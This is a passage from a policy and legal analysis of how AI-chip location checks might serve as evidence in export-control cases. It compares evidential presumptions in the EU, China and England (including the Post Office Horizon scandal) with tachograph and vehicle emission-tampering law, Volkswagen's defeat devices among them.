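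The draft's committee note is still a good guide for companies that design location checks. It suggests that judges ask what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system. NVIDIA should expect the defence to ask these questions whether or not the rule is adopted.

### What a valid signature leaves open

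Even if the judge admits the signed reply of 9 March and the signature is valid, the jury still has to decide several questions that the signature cannot settle.

| Question for the jury | What the records show | Other evidence prosecutors could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the chip's key sign a fresh challenge? | Yes, if the signature and NVIDIA's certificates are valid | Little more is necessary |
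| Where was the chip? | Within 3,000 km of Singapore | Shipping papers, an inspection, replies to other landmarks |
| Who held it? | Nothing | Invoices, leases, witnesses |
| Why did it stop replying? | Nothing | Power and network logs, an examination of the chip |
| Did anyone else have the key? | Nothing | Evidence about the chip's design and condition |

The chip might have stopped replying because somebody sold, unplugged or broke it, or because a network cable failed. If it were in the key-wiping enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose, a break-in would also stop it from replying, and someone in Singapore would find it hard to tell the break-in from a power cut.

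It is harder to establish that only the chip still had the key, because researchers have broken some attestation systems through physical access to the hardware. This is unlikely to make a signed record inadmissible, since the standard for authentication is low, but a jury may give the record less weight. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical attacks by well-resourced actors as an open challenge.

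The effect of possible tampering depends on which side relies on the signature. If the company produces prompt, valid replies to prove that its chips never moved, prosecutors can answer that it could have tampered with them because they were in its own building. The company gains less from arguing that there was tampering when the evidence against it is a late or missing reply, because an operator who had defeated the system would normally use that ability to pass the checks. The argument would help the company if prosecutors relied on a valid reply from a landmark in China, since somebody else might have been using its key.

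A judge can exclude a general demonstration of hacking. Furman cites a 2019 federal appeals decision that upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the defendant's case. The company's lawyers would do better with evidence that an attack works on this model of chip, with the firmware it had in March, and that somebody had the time and skill to carry it out.

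### How often a failed check means diversion

The analyst may also tell the jury that the check wrongly flags only 1 per cent of chips that have not been diverted. This does not mean that a flagged chip is 99 per cent likely to be in the wrong place.

Suppose suppliers have sold 1,000,000 chips abroad and smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them. The check catches 90 per cent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 995,000. These figures are invented.

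Correct flags: 5,000 × 0.9 = 4,500

False flags: 995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950

Share of flags that are correct: 4,500 ÷ (4,500 + 9,950) = 4,500 ÷ 14,450 ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the flagged chips are where they should be, because undiverted chips far outnumber diverted ones. The check also misses 500 diverted chips. If the false-alarm rate were one in a thousand, as in the earlier example about reports to BIS, there would be only 995 false flags, and 82 per cent of all flags would be correct.

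Errors on consecutive nights are seldom independent, because a broken router is often still broken the next night. This limits how much repeating the check helps. If the errors were independent, about 4,050 diverted chips and 100 honest ones would fail both times, so 98 per cent of the chips that failed twice would be diverted ones. If instead half of the false alarms lasted and every flagged diverted chip failed again, the share would rise only to 47 per cent. For the same reason, the failure of all forty servers together is not conclusive evidence that smugglers took them, because one faulty switch could have disconnected them all.

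What a 31 per cent chance is good for depends on what the government wants to do next.

| Use | What the government has to show | Is one flag enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Usually no set probability, though BIS needs consent abroad | Yes |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime | Possibly, but supporting facts would help |
| Civil penalty for diversion | Diversion is more likely than not | No |
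| Civil penalty for failing to answer a check that the licence requires | The failure is more likely than not | Often, unless the licence excuses faults |
| Criminal conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including the mental element | No |

The flags are best used to choose which chips to inspect. An inspector who followed them would find a diverted chip 31 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for one who picked chips at random.

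The Supreme Court has never set a percentage for probable cause, and it does not require the police to be more likely right than wrong. A judge might therefore accept a 31 percent chance, but should first ask whether NVIDIA had ruled out a network fault. A US warrant would not authorize a search in Kuala Lumpur, though it could cover the distributor's office in California.

For civil penalties, the result depends on which breach BIS alleges. The 31 per cent chance that a flagged chip has been diverted is too low to prove diversion. But the Kuala Lumpur licence also requires the company to answer location checks, and the server's records are direct evidence that one chip did not answer. To prove that breach, BIS would not need to show where the chip went. The company's best defence would be that the licence did not cover faults outside its control.

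A conviction for diversion needs much more. Before the check, the odds that a given chip had been diverted were 1 to 199. A diverted chip is 90 times as likely to be flagged as one that was not diverted (90 per cent against 1 per cent), so the flag raises the odds to 90 to 199. The law sets no number for reasonable doubt, but suppose a juror wanted to be 95 per cent sure (odds of 19 to 1). The other evidence would then have to be about 42 times as likely if the company had diverted the chip as if it had not. A shipping document that listed the chip's serial number and an address in Shenzhen could easily meet that standard.

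If prosecutors had only the failed check, the judge should acquit both defendants without sending the case to the jury. A jury could reasonably convict if prosecutors also had the shipping document, an empty rack and an email in which the manager told a colleague to change the customer's name in the log. The email would matter most against the manager, because nothing the chip signed could show what he knew.

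### Keeping the chip and the logs fit for trial

The empty rack and the altered log are useful only if prosecutors can show that nobody changed the evidence after investigators found it. They do this with the chain of custody, the record of who held an item, when, and what they did with it. *Melendez-Diaz* does not require everyone who handled an item to testify, and gaps in the chain usually affect the weight of evidence, not its admissibility. But a gap is especially damaging when the charge is tampering, because the defence can say that an investigator caused the change.

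Chips need more care than most exhibits. Switching one on may load different firmware or overwrite stored measurements, so an examination can destroy what the examiner was looking for. Investigators and chip suppliers should do the following:

- Save each check in full, with the random number, signature, key certificates, clock readings and any missed reply. Another expert cannot retest a bare "pass" or "fail".
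- Keep the clock's calibration records, proof of the landmark's location, and the versions of the checking software and reference values in use that day.
- Hash every log at the moment of copying, note who made the copy, and give the hash to somebody outside both the company and the investigation.
- Lock away the original disk where the law allows its seizure, and work only on copies.
- Photograph the chip in its rack, with its serial number and cables, before anyone unplugs it. If it is running, have a specialist challenge it there and save the reply.
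- Seal the chip in a numbered tamper-evident bag. At each handover, both people should sign, record the time and check the seal.
- Agree on a test plan before switching the chip on again, invite the defence's expert where possible, and film the test.
- Keep records of false alarms and of checks that the company's chips passed. The error rate depends on them, and prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused.

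## When the law presumes that a computer record is right

In the California trial, prosecutors had to offer evidence that NVIDIA's records were genuine before the jury could consider them. Some legal systems reduce this work with an evidential presumption, a rule that a court takes a fact as true unless the other side shows reason to doubt it. The EU applies presumptions to records that an officially approved company has helped to seal, and Chinese courts have a similar rule for data on a blockchain. English criminal courts apply a much broader presumption that computers work properly. The Post Office relied on this presumption for years while it prosecuted innocent people who ran its branches.

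### Seals, timestamps and ledgers in the EU

The EU's rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, which covers electronic identification and "trust services" such as electronic signatures. An electronic seal is an organisation's counterpart to a personal signature and shows where a document came from. An electronic timestamp ties data to a date and time. The EU added ledgers to the trust services when it amended eIDAS in 2024. The recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law, define a ledger as a sequence of records meant to protect their content and order. A hash chain is a simple example.

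A court in the EU may not reject any of these just because it is electronic or lacks official approval. But only "qualified" versions, which involve an approved provider, carry a presumption. For ledgers, the presumption covers the records' "unique and accurate sequential chronological ordering" and their integrity, according to the text in the legal database Better Regulation.

| Qualified service | What a court presumes | What remains open |
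| --- | --- | --- |
| Seal | The data came from the named organisation and nobody has changed them since | When the organisation sealed them, and whether they are true |
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate and nobody has changed the data since | Who produced the data, and whether they are true |
| Ledger | The records are in their original order and nobody has changed them | Whether they are true |

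The other side can normally rebut these presumptions with evidence. The presumptions would have helped the European Commission against the developer that trained a model for 75 days and documented only 46. If the developer had put a qualified timestamp on its log every evening, a court would have presumed that all 75 days of entries existed on the dates shown, and the developer would have had to explain why the longer log was wrong. But a timestamp does not show that a log is the only version, so a dishonest developer might keep two timestamped logs. If the law names the ledger a developer must use, a ledger deals with this better because both versions would appear in the same sequence.

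A chip's ordinary attestation signature would receive none of these presumptions. A qualified seal requires a certificate issued to an organisation by an approved provider, and the device holding the key must have passed official certification. But the chip's certificate comes from NVIDIA's own certificate authority and identifies a piece of hardware. Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) similarly requires one or more approved providers to create and manage the ledger, and any later change to the data must be immediately detectable. A court could still admit the chip's signature and believe it, but the party relying on it would have to prove that it was sound.

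NVIDIA could buy qualified timestamps from an approved provider without becoming one itself. Each night its server would hash the results of all its location checks and send the hash to the provider. A court in the EU would then presume that the night's file existed at the time stamped and that nobody had altered it since. The court would not presume that the landmark server had timed the chip's reply correctly, because the provider certifies only when it received the hash.

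In return for this legal privilege, the providers must accept supervision by a national authority and pass an independent audit at least every two years. If a provider causes damage by failing to meet its duties, eIDAS presumes that the failure was intentional or negligent unless the provider proves otherwise.

### Blockchain evidence in China

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which makes it difficult for any one of them to alter past entries. A Chinese court accepted blockchain records as evidence in 2018, in a copyright dispute between two companies, Hangzhou Huatai Yimei and Shenzhen Daotong. Yu (2021), in *How Chinese Courts Review Electronic Evidence Stored on Blockchain*, calls this the first case to discuss and confirm the admissibility of blockchain evidence. According to Managing IP's *China patent*, the court hashed a file from the evidence-storage service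 Baoquan.com, compared the result with the hash on the blockchains, and concluded that the file was intact.

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, turned this approach into general rules in its *Online Litigation Rules of the People's Courts* (2021), which took effect on 1 August 2021. According to the court's announcement, *The SPC Releases the Rules of Online Litigation of People’s Court* (2021), the rules have legal effect in more than 3,500 courts. They apply mostly to civil and administrative cases, with a limited role in criminal ones.

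Under Article 16, if a file matches the version on the blockchain, a court may find that nobody has tampered with it since it was stored there. The other side can offer contrary evidence or challenge the storage under Article 17. The judge then considers, among other things, whether the storage service meets official standards, and whether the party that submitted the file has a stake in the service and used it to interfere with the process. A log that the Kuala Lumpur company kept on its own blockchain would therefore deserve little trust.

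Article 18 deals with what happened to data before storage. China Justice Observer explains that blockchain technology cannot guarantee that data were authentic when they were stored, so the court has to examine their authenticity if a party objects. The court can ask the party that produced the data to show their source and how they were generated. If the Kuala Lumpur company had entered a false name for the Malaysian customer in March and stored the log that night, the file would still match the blockchain. Its opponent could give reasons to doubt the name, such as payments from a Chinese firm, and the judge could then require the company to produce the contract behind the entry.

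The EU and Chinese rules are sensibly limited because they presume only what the sealing or storage can show, and not that the computer that produced the record is reliable.

### How English law came to trust computers

English law once had a safeguard against faulty computers, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer's document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document.

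In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from 2000. Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time. This presumption comes from the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. If the defence shows that the software may not have been working, the party relying on the record has to prove that it was.

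The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Law Commission made a "colossal" error. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, he attributes the error to the assumptions that operators can see most computer errors and that most errors come from what operators type. The Post Office had supported the repeal when the Law Commission consulted on it.

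In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which self-employed subpostmasters used to run local branches. If a fault made Horizon count a £2,000 cash delivery twice, the screen would show £4,000 when the safe held only £2,000. The Post Office would see a £2,000 shortfall, and it could demand the money from the subpostmaster and charge them with theft or false accounting. Although it was the alleged victim, the Post Office also investigated these cases and often prosecuted them itself.

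Subpostmasters had little chance of rebutting the presumption. The inquiry into the scandal heard that the Post Office knew of faults that subpostmasters could not have seen, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The prosecution used the shortfalls as evidence of the crime, and an opinion article in Computer Weekly describes Marshall's view that defendants could only point to those same shortfalls when they had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury.

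### The 2019 judgment and the quashed convictions

In December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon in a civil claim by more than 500 people, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs, errors and defects had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely without a subpostmaster's knowledge. The claimants had to raise millions of pounds from a litigation funder to obtain these findings, which few people facing a theft charge could do.

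The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment in April 2021. Individual appeals were slow, so in May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed qualifying convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without an appeal. Solicitors Journal puts the number of wrongful convictions at more than 700. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the legislation was meant to overturn around 900. The higher figure probably includes cases brought by prosecutors other than the Post Office.

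How much the presumption contributed to the convictions is debatable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes them to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and notes that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

Section 69 was also weaker than its wording suggests. In a 1993 shoplifting case, *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the computer behind the shop's tills, although she was not a computer expert. The Post Office could probably have found a Fujitsu employee to do the same for Horizon. In the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, branches used an older accounting program called Capture. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the program was faulty. By May 2026 two Capture users' appeals against conviction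 were before the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing both. If the appeals succeed, section 69 will have failed to prevent the same kind of injustice as in the Horizon cases.

Still, section 69 required someone to testify to the computer's reliability in court, where the defence could ask about known faults. Under the presumption, the Post Office could prosecute without calling such a witness.

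### Reform since the 2025 call for evidence

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. It proposed to change the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. The reform would not cover material that a device merely captures or records. The ministry's examples of such material included text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts.

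NVIDIA's location checks record both a measurement and a program's output. The 30 milliseconds that a reply took is the measurement, like a breathalyser readout, and the "failed" mark beside it is the output, like a Horizon balance. The law could therefore stop presuming that the mark is right but still presume that the measurement is, even though an error in the landmark server's clock would make both wrong.

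BCS, Britain's professional body for IT, told the ministry that rebutting the presumption was "exceptionally difficult". According to Computer Weekly's *Computer and law experts respond to call for opinions on computer evidence*, BCS was concerned that defendants in cases like Horizon had struggled to get system logs and error reports. The lawyer Stephen Mason wanted experts to write and regularly update a code of practice for judges and lawyers. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* called both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because criminal justice now uses AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities.

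In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to bring back section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew that amendment and proposed a more flexible one in March (also reproduced by Parallel Parliament). It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This was a better proposal because prosecutors would not have had to call a witness for every undisputed printout. She withdrew it too, after the minister indicated that the government preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure.

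During the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot described a letter in which the minister compared other countries' rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He pointed out that criminal courts in those countries had continued to function. These rules differ in what they test. India's certificate includes a file's hash, which can show that nobody changed a copy but not that the program that produced the file worked correctly.

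The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). It also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The draft seems narrower than what Chakrabarti wanted, since it is meant to promote compliance with existing hearsay provisions. One of these, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, applies when a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied. The party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. This would help a defendant if an NVIDIA employee had typed in the wrong position for a landmark server, but not if the timing software had a hidden bug.

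In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee signed a set of amended rules, but the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) do not record whether the set included the computer-evidence draft. On its website in September 2026, the Ministry of Justice was still promising a summary of the responses to its call for evidence "in due course".

### A location check in an English court

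Suppose the Kuala Lumpur company had borrowed from a London bank, using its 200 servers as security. In May the site manager signed a statement that all of them were still in the building. English prosecutors charge him with fraud, and their main evidence is NVIDIA's record that 40 servers failed their checks.

Under the presumption, the court would assume that NVIDIA's system had worked unless the manager pointed to evidence that it might not have. Prosecutors would still have to prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt. But Chakrabarti argues that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases, and calculations about rare faults support her argument.

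Imagine a bug that spoils one check in ten million. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with one check a day, NVIDIA would see it three or four times a year:

100,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000,000 = 3.65

The Kuala Lumpur company, with 1,600 chips, would expect to see it about once every 17 years. The manager could honestly believe that nothing like this had ever happened, while NVIDIA had a file of similar complaints. The manager would then face the problem Baroness Kidron raised in the March debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, when she asked how people can make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

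Prosecutors have good arguments for keeping the presumption. Daily checks on the forty servers' 320 chips would produce 9,600 results in 30 days. If a defendant could demand proof for each result, he could make the trial unaffordable without identifying any fault. NVIDIA's records are also better than Horizon's in one respect, because an outside expert can test a signature again years later. And the manager may be the person best able to settle the question, since he can let someone count the servers if they never left the building.

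His lawyers would answer that he may have lost his job, and with it his access to the building, long before the trial. A valid signature does not show that the landmark's clock was accurate or why a reply is missing. NVIDIA is not a neutral witness, because it could lose customers and face questions from BIS if it admitted that its checks were faulty. Much of the presumption's effect also comes before any trial. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because they saw no way to win, so no jury considered whether Horizon was at fault in their cases.

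The defence has the better case as long as only NVIDIA holds the information needed to challenge the record. A fair compromise would let prosecutors use the presumption only after NVIDIA had given the defence that information.

| What NVIDIA should disclose | Why the manager needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Known faults in the chip, its firmware and the checking software, including faults found after March | A bug may explain the failed checks |
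| Complaints and false alarms from other customers | He cannot see a pattern from one site |
| Everyone who could alter the stored results, and a log of what they did | Somebody may have changed the record, as Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts |
| Changes to the software or to the time limit for replies around the date of the failure | Forty servers may have failed because the test changed |
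| Reports that someone has extracted signing keys from this model | The signature may not have come from the chip |

NVIDIA would object that a list of faults is commercially sensitive and would help smugglers. The court could restrict the list to the defence's expert and forbid the expert to share it. Making NVIDIA cooperate would be harder, because the company is in California and is not a party to the case. English prosecutors have to disclose relevant material they hold, but they may never have received NVIDIA's list. If the presumption applied only when the list was disclosed, the court would not need to compel anyone. If NVIDIA refused, prosecutors could still use the record, but they would have to call a witness and prove that the system had worked.

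After full disclosure, the manager should have to identify a specific reason for doubt, such as a software update on 8 March or a similar failure at another data centre, but that reason should not have to be the most likely explanation. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the system had worked properly on the nights in question. No presumption should cover where the servers went, who moved them or what the manager knew.

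BIS could reasonably have an easier rule to meet when it seeks a civil penalty for a missed location check. The operator usually knows more than BIS about its own network and power supply, so the operator should have to give a credible innocent explanation. The operator should still receive the list of known faults first, because a fine of twice the value of forty servers could bankrupt it.

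## Truck tachographs and vehicle emission controls: two older laws against tampering

Owners of trucks and cars were tampering with devices in their own vehicles long before AI chips had location checks. In the EU, a truck driver may normally drive for nine hours a day, and a recorder in the cab called a tachograph shows whether the driver has kept to the limit. A haulier whose driver secretly drives for eleven hours gets 22 per cent more driving that day. In the United States, the owner of a diesel pickup can gain power and save fuel by disabling the equipment that cleans its exhaust. Both the EU and the United States forbid such tampering, and officials have had decades to learn how well these laws work.

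### Seals, workshops and remote checks

The EU's tachograph rules are in *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Tachograph Regulation. A digital tachograph consists of a unit in the cab and a sensor that measures the vehicle's movement. It identifies the driver by a personal smart card and records speed, distance, driving time and rest. According to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), vehicles first registered since 21 August 2023 need a version that also logs border crossings and the places where the vehicle loads or unloads. This version also records the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving.

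Only workshops approved by a national authority may install or repair a tachograph. The workshop checks that the device works, then puts seals bearing its own mark on the device and its vulnerable connections. A mechanic who has to break a seal to repair something else on the truck must leave a written statement on board giving the date, time and reason. An approved workshop must then check the tachograph and replace the seal within seven days. An honest haulier can therefore explain a broken seal with a document written at the time, which a dishonest haulier would have to forge.

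An approved workshop must also inspect every tachograph at least once every two years. It checks that the seals are intact and looks for manipulation devices or traces of their use.

Workshops have a conflict of interest because the hauliers whose tachographs they inspect are their customers. The regulation requires national authorities to audit each workshop's procedures every two years and to make unannounced technical audits of at least 10 per cent of workshops a year. If the authority audits only this minimum and picks at random, a workshop that seals manipulated tachographs for three years has only a 27 per cent chance of an unannounced audit in that time (1 − 0.9³). The authority can also withdraw a workshop's approval, along with the electronic cards it needs to calibrate tachographs. These cards expire after a year at most, so the authority regularly has to decide whether a workshop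 should get a new one.

Newer tachographs can send data over a short range to a roadside officer when queried, even while the truck is moving. The data includes the latest attempt to breach security, the longest interruption of the power supply and any conflict between measurements of the truck's motion. The regulation forbids automatic fines based on this data. Officers may use it only to decide which trucks to stop, and must delete it within three hours unless it indicates manipulation or misuse. If they reasonably suspect fraud after checking a truck, they can send the truck to a workshop for tests, and may remove any manipulation device as evidence.

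This caution is consistent with the earlier calculation about false alarms from AI chips. The regulation defines an "event" as abnormal operation that may come from attempted fraud, and a "fault" as abnormal operation that may come from a malfunction.

When a tachograph breaks down, the haulier must still keep records. The haulier must have it repaired as soon as circumstances permit, and on the road if the truck cannot return to base within a week. Until then, the driver records the hours by hand. A similar rule for the Kuala Lumpur company would have required a signed daily statement of where the forty servers that were not reporting were located and who was using them.

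### Offences and the haulier's licence

Article 32 of the regulation forbids falsifying, concealing, suppressing or destroying tachograph data. It also forbids any manipulation that could have this effect, so the authorities do not have to show that a particular entry is false. The vehicle may not carry a device capable of such manipulation, even if nobody has used it. EU countries must also ban the production, distribution, advertising and sale of devices "constructed and/or intended" for manipulating tachographs.

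Each country sets its own penalties. In France, falsifying tachograph data or altering the device carries up to a year in prison and a fine of €30,000, and the authorities take the truck off the road until the device is fixed. Hauliers are liable for their drivers' offences, though a country may exempt hauliers that trained and checked their drivers properly and gave them no incentive to cheat.

For many hauliers the bigger threat is losing the licence to operate. Under a separate EU regulation from 2009, a haulier and its named transport manager must both be of "good repute". The regulation's list of most serious infringements includes having a device in the vehicle that can falsify tachograph records. If either is penalised for one of these infringements in any EU country, the haulier's home authority must consider whether the haulier or the manager has lost good repute. Unless the authority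 decides that loss of repute would be disproportionate, the company can lose its licence, and the manager cannot simply take the same job at another haulier.

Even EU countries could not always enforce tachograph rules across borders. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country could not punish a breach of the Tachograph Regulation committed in another member state, even if nobody had yet punished it there. French officers who found proof that a driver had manipulated a tachograph in Belgium, for example, could not fine him. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1258 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) allowed such penalties, and also covers offences committed outside the EU. The EU needed this new law even though its members already shared the same rules and had a duty to help each other enforce them, whereas the United States and Malaysia have no such shared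 rules for AI chips.

### How common tachograph manipulation is

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many trucks have manipulated tachographs. The best-known estimates come from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011), and more recent counts come from its *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024).

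| Figure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 3% of roadside checks, 2007–08 | National reports of 300,000 recording-equipment offences in nine million checks | Combines misuse with manipulation, and officers may have stopped suspicious trucks |
| 10–20% of roadside checks in the UK | Informal information from European police and inspection bodies | No published method |
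| 2% of all trucks and buses with tachographs | The Commission's own assumption, based on the roadside results | Not a measurement |
| 12% of all offences found, 2021–22 | National reports covering roadside checks and visits to companies | Counts offences rather than vehicles, and includes malfunctions |

The 3 per cent figure probably overstates physical tampering. The same police and inspection bodies told the Commission that about 40 per cent of tachograph fraud involved driver cards, such as driving on a colleague's card, and about 30 per cent involved interference with the device's signals. If those shares are right, officers found physical tampering in about 1 per cent of checks. They surely missed some, because manipulation devices are hard to see at the roadside.

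The Commission guessed that the rate for the whole fleet was lower than the roadside rate, because officers pick out suspicious trucks, but not much lower, because many offences go undetected. It then converted its 2 per cent figure into 45,000 vehicles. This is inconsistent with its statement that six million vehicles had tachographs, since 2 per cent of six million is 120,000.

The later figures are no easier to interpret. Twelve per cent of the 3.03 million offences that officers found in 2021 and 2022 is about 364,000, or roughly one for every 300 working days they checked, and some of these offences involved broken tachographs. Enforcement capacity also shrank between the two latest reporting periods. The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of units of equipment for this work fell from 13,031 to 8,336.

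To measure how common tampering is among trucks, officers would have to choose trucks at random and send each to a trustworthy workshop for a full examination. BIS could avoid the same gap in its knowledge about AI chips by reserving a small share of its inspections, perhaps one in ten, for sites chosen at random. Its other inspections would catch more offenders, but BIS would need the random ones to estimate how common tampering was.

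The 2011 assessment also found weaknesses in the seals and workshops, the two things the system relied on most. The quality of seals varied between countries, some were easy to forge, and fakes were sold online. The EU has since set a technical standard for seals. Authorities estimated that around 30 per cent of the workshops in the older, paper-based network had been involved in fraud, and tried to keep them out of the digital one. Government approval of private AI chip auditors would provide little assurance without similar screening.

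### The Clean Air Act's two bans

Section 203 of the US Clean Air Act separately bans tampering with vehicle emission controls and selling the means to do it. The tampering ban forbids removing the controls or making them inoperative. Once the vehicle has reached its buyer, the ban applies only to people who do this knowingly. Until 1990 it covered manufacturers, dealers, repair shops and fleet operators, but not private owners. Congress then extended it to "any person", which closed a gap for car owners that still exists for owners who alter their own AI chips.

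The second ban covers making, selling or installing a part if "a principal effect" is to bypass or defeat an emission control. It applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that buyers will use the part that way. Repairs are exempt if the control works properly afterwards.

Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting* lists civil penalties of up to $45,268 for each engine and $4,527 for each sale of a defeat device. The larger penalty applies to manufacturers and dealers that tamper, and the smaller one applies to individual owners. The government raises these amounts for inflation, so the current limits are higher.

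### Volkswagen

The most famous case of tampering with emission controls was by a manufacturer, Volkswagen. From 2009 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The controls worked fully during a test but not on the road, where some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars in the United States and around 11 million worldwide had software of this kind.

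The official tests could not expose the deception, because Volkswagen had designed the software to pass them. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and both exceeded the emissions limit by a wide margin. The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software update, but California's regulators tested updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models.

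In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies. It had conspired to defraud the United States and its own customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstructed justice when employees who expected an investigation destroyed documents, and imported cars using false statements. According to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and agreed to pay another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Together these come to about $7,300 for each US car involved. Separate settlements, mainly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners, cost Volkswagen far more.

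Individuals were harder to bring to trial. A US judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager, to seven years in prison, but the FBI could arrest him only because he had gone to Florida on holiday. US prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

The case matters for AI chips because attestation relies on the manufacturer. NVIDIA publishes the expected fingerprint of its firmware, so if it shipped firmware that misreported a chip's location, the chip would pass every check. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA has done this, but BIS should not have to take its word. An independent laboratory could do the equivalent of a road test by buying chips through ordinary dealers, running them at known sites, including some outside the permitted area, and comparing their true locations with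 those NVIDIA's system reports. The laboratory should not tell NVIDIA which chips it has.

### Tuned trucks and the companies that sell the tools

Owners and garages also tamper with emission controls after the sale. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that they had removed the controls from some 550,000 diesel pickups over the previous decade, around 15 per cent of those that originally had them. CBS News reports that this led to 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides, or about a ton per truck.

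Unlike the European Commission, the EPA based its estimate on evidence from its civil investigations, including the sales of companies that supplied the parts and software. Its figure therefore did not depend on officers stopping trucks and spotting the changes. The estimate leaves out sellers that the EPA never investigated, so the true number may well be higher.

Suing sellers is also more efficient than suing owners, although sellers often cannot pay. In 2018 Derive Systems, a Florida company, settled a case about some 363,000 products, many of them software that defeated emission controls. Because the company had limited finances, its civil penalty was only $300,000, or about 83 cents a product. It also agreed to spend about $6.25 million on complying with the law. Rudy's Performance Parts, a North Carolina company, agreed to much heavier penalties in 2024, when it and its owner were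 to pay a total of $10 million in criminal fines and civil penalties.

Online marketplaces have been harder to hold responsible. In 2023 the government sued eBay over more than 343,000 defeat devices on its website. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that eBay had not sold the devices itself and was protected by a law that shields websites from liability for their users' content.

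### The end of criminal cases over onboard diagnostics

For years prosecutors also brought criminal charges against people who disabled, or sold ways to disable, onboard diagnostics, the computer system that monitors a vehicle's emission controls and turns on the "check engine" light. The Justice Department stopped on 21 January 2026, though civil penalties remain possible. It said in a public post that it was "exercising its enforcement discretion to no longer pursue criminal charges" under the Clean Air Act for this kind of tampering (reproduced in CDLLife's *DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges for diesel deletes and tunes*, 2026). Its stated reasons were sound enforcement principles, efficient use of resources and "avoiding overcriminalization of federal environmental law" (quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering*, 2026).

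The argument that such tampering is no crime appears in an internal memo by Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche, which CBS News has seen, but not in the public statement. It depends on the wording of the Act. The two bans in section 203 carry civil penalties, so prosecutors had relied on a different section, which makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device that the Act requires someone to maintain. In July 2025 the lawyers for Tracy Coiteux, a body shop owner appealing against her conviction, argued that onboard diagnostic software is not "required to be maintained". If they are right, disabling it is only a civil offence.

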